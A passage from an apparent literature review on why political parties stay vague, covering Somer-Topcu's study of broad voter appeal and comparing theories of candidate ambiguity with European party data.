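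Han's result could also explain why studies of vagueness about overall left-right position reach conflicting results. If a party is precise about immigration but silent about pensions, its score will depend on how much weight the measure gives each issue.

### Votes for parties with a broad appeal

*Everything to Everyone* (Somer-Topcu, 2014) examines whether parties gain votes by appealing to people with different opinions. The study covers 60 parties in nine Western European countries and 241 changes in their vote share between elections. It measures broad appeal by how much voters disagree about a party's left-right position, from 0 if everyone places it at the same point to 1 if their answers are evenly spread across the scale.

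An increase of 0.10 in this disagreement went with a gain of about 2.3 percentage points in the vote. The average change in disagreement was only 0.04, which corresponds to about 0.9 percentage points, while the average party gained or lost 3.3 percentage points between elections. Other things being equal, a party that moved one point closer to the average voter on a ten-point scale lost about 2.4 percentage points.

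Somer-Topcu also compared where voters placed parties with where experts did. When disagreement about a party rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a voter who is 2.5 points from the party's expert-rated position sees it as about 0.7 points closer on average. The result hardly changes when the analysis leaves out people who identify with the party, so it isn't only due to loyal supporters projecting their views. But guessing could also produce it. A voter at 4 who has no idea where an extreme party at 9 stands might guess 5, which makes the party seem four points closer than it is.

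A party can appeal broadly with a precise platform. In 2001 the Danish Liberal Party won votes with more generous welfare policies and stricter immigration rules, and it could have been precise about both. In 1998 Germany's Social Democrats campaigned with both the left-wing Oskar Lafontaine and the more moderate Gerhard Schröder. Voters may have disagreed about where the party stood because some were thinking of Lafontaine and others of Schröder. Somer-Topcu acknowledges that the study does not measure what parties said, so it can't show how much of the voters' disagreement came from a deliberate strategy.

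Before the 2006 election, the Swedish Moderate Party's new leader, Fredrik Reinfeldt, reversed its economic policy to appeal to the centre but kept its right-wing support for nuclear power. Voters' disagreement about the party's position rose from 0.21 to about 0.30, and its vote share rose by 11 percentage points. By Somer-Topcu's estimate, the extra disagreement would account for about two of those points. But some of the disagreement may have come from voters who hadn't yet heard about the change, and a popular new leader could have won the votes without any ambiguity.

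Success can also cause disagreement about where a party stands. Suppose all of a party's original supporters place it at 7. It then becomes popular for an unrelated reason, and its new supporters, who stand at 5, assume that it agrees with them. Disagreement about the party has risen because it gained votes. Somer-Topcu gets similar results when measuring disagreement among a party's supporters alone, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because supporters are the people whose views would change in this way. A party may also be vague because it expects to win, as in Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton's model, where the stronger candidate can be vaguer.

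A politician from Germany's Free Democratic Party warned Somer-Topcu in 2008 that the party's strong supporters would leave if it became soft on their issue, while other voters might stay away because "they won't believe you that you really do it from your heart". This resembles Kartik and McAfee's explanation of why popular positions can look insincere. Somer-Topcu did not find a point beyond which parties lost votes by broadening their appeal, but the study covers only the next election, before voters have seen whether the party can keep its different promises.

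### How the theories' predictions compare with the field data

Most theories of ambiguity concern two candidates who each want a majority, but the European data come from systems in which several parties can win seats. European findings that don't fit a theory are therefore only weak evidence against it. Several predictions have also not been tested directly in any of these studies.

If candidates are vague because they don't know what the median voter wants, they should be vaguer where polls are scarce or opinion is changing quickly. None of the studies measures either condition. Galindo-Silva builds on Glazer's theory but uses economic volatility to measure how risky extreme parties seem, not how well parties know the electorate.

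Han's finding is a partial test of whether uncertainty about the median voter makes parties vague, because polarisation makes the median harder to locate. If 51 percent of voters stand at 20 and the rest at 80, the median is 20. If two percent of the electorate then move from 20 to 80, the median jumps to 80. A poll with a margin of error of three points can't distinguish these cases, but the same error matters little if most voters are near 50. Uncertainty about the median can therefore explain why parties are vague about secondary issues that divide voters, but not why they become clearer about their main ones. A better test would compare what the same candidates said before and after a surprising poll.

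If candidates fear flip-flopping, they should be vague early in a campaign and clearer later. Manifestos appear once per election and expert surveys every few years, so neither can show this change. Researchers would need to follow candidates' statements on the same issue from week to week. Even then, a candidate who became clearer might have been waiting for a poll, or for the rival to speak first. Comparing issues could help separate these explanations. Tomz and Van Houweling found that voters punish changes of position on taxes more than on abortion, so candidates who fear flip-flopping should be especially slow to commit on taxes, even when they expect to learn equally little about voters' views on both issues.

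Kartik and McAfee's character model predicts that strategic candidates will take precise positions away from the centre, and that voters will find candidates more sincere the further they stand from it. Extreme parties are clear in the data of Galindo-Silva and of Lo, Proksch and Slapin, which fits the first prediction. But candidates in the centre are just as precise in the model, so it doesn't explain why real centrists are vaguer. The model could explain this only if candidates could also stay silent and if silence appealed more to those who would otherwise have chosen the centre. None of the party studies measures voters' views of sincerity, so they don't test the second prediction.

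Aragonès and Neeman's model predicts the opposite, that candidates can be vague when they stand far apart. Bräuninger and Giger's results fit this prediction, but Galindo-Silva's do not. Bräuninger and Giger also find that a party's manifesto is about 3 percent more ambiguous for each point of distance from its nearest competitor. This effect is small but consistent with Aragones and Postlewaite's argument that vagueness is harder to sustain when a rival can easily offer the same voters something clearer.

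If politicians stay vague to keep their freedom to respond to events, they should be vaguer when the future is uncertain. Galindo-Silva found no evidence that centrist parties were especially vague when growth was low or in countries with a history of financial crises. However, the analysis compares parties within the same country and year. If a crisis made every party vaguer by the same amount, as this theory might suggest, the comparison would not detect it.

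The Chapel Hill survey rates parties' blurriness on both economic issues and social values. Researchers could therefore also use it to check whether parties are vaguest about the economy, as Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton's model implies, or about moral and religious questions, as Kamada and Kojima's suggestion implies. Galindo-Silva analyzes the two separately and finds that centrists are vaguer than extremists on both, a pattern neither theory predicts.
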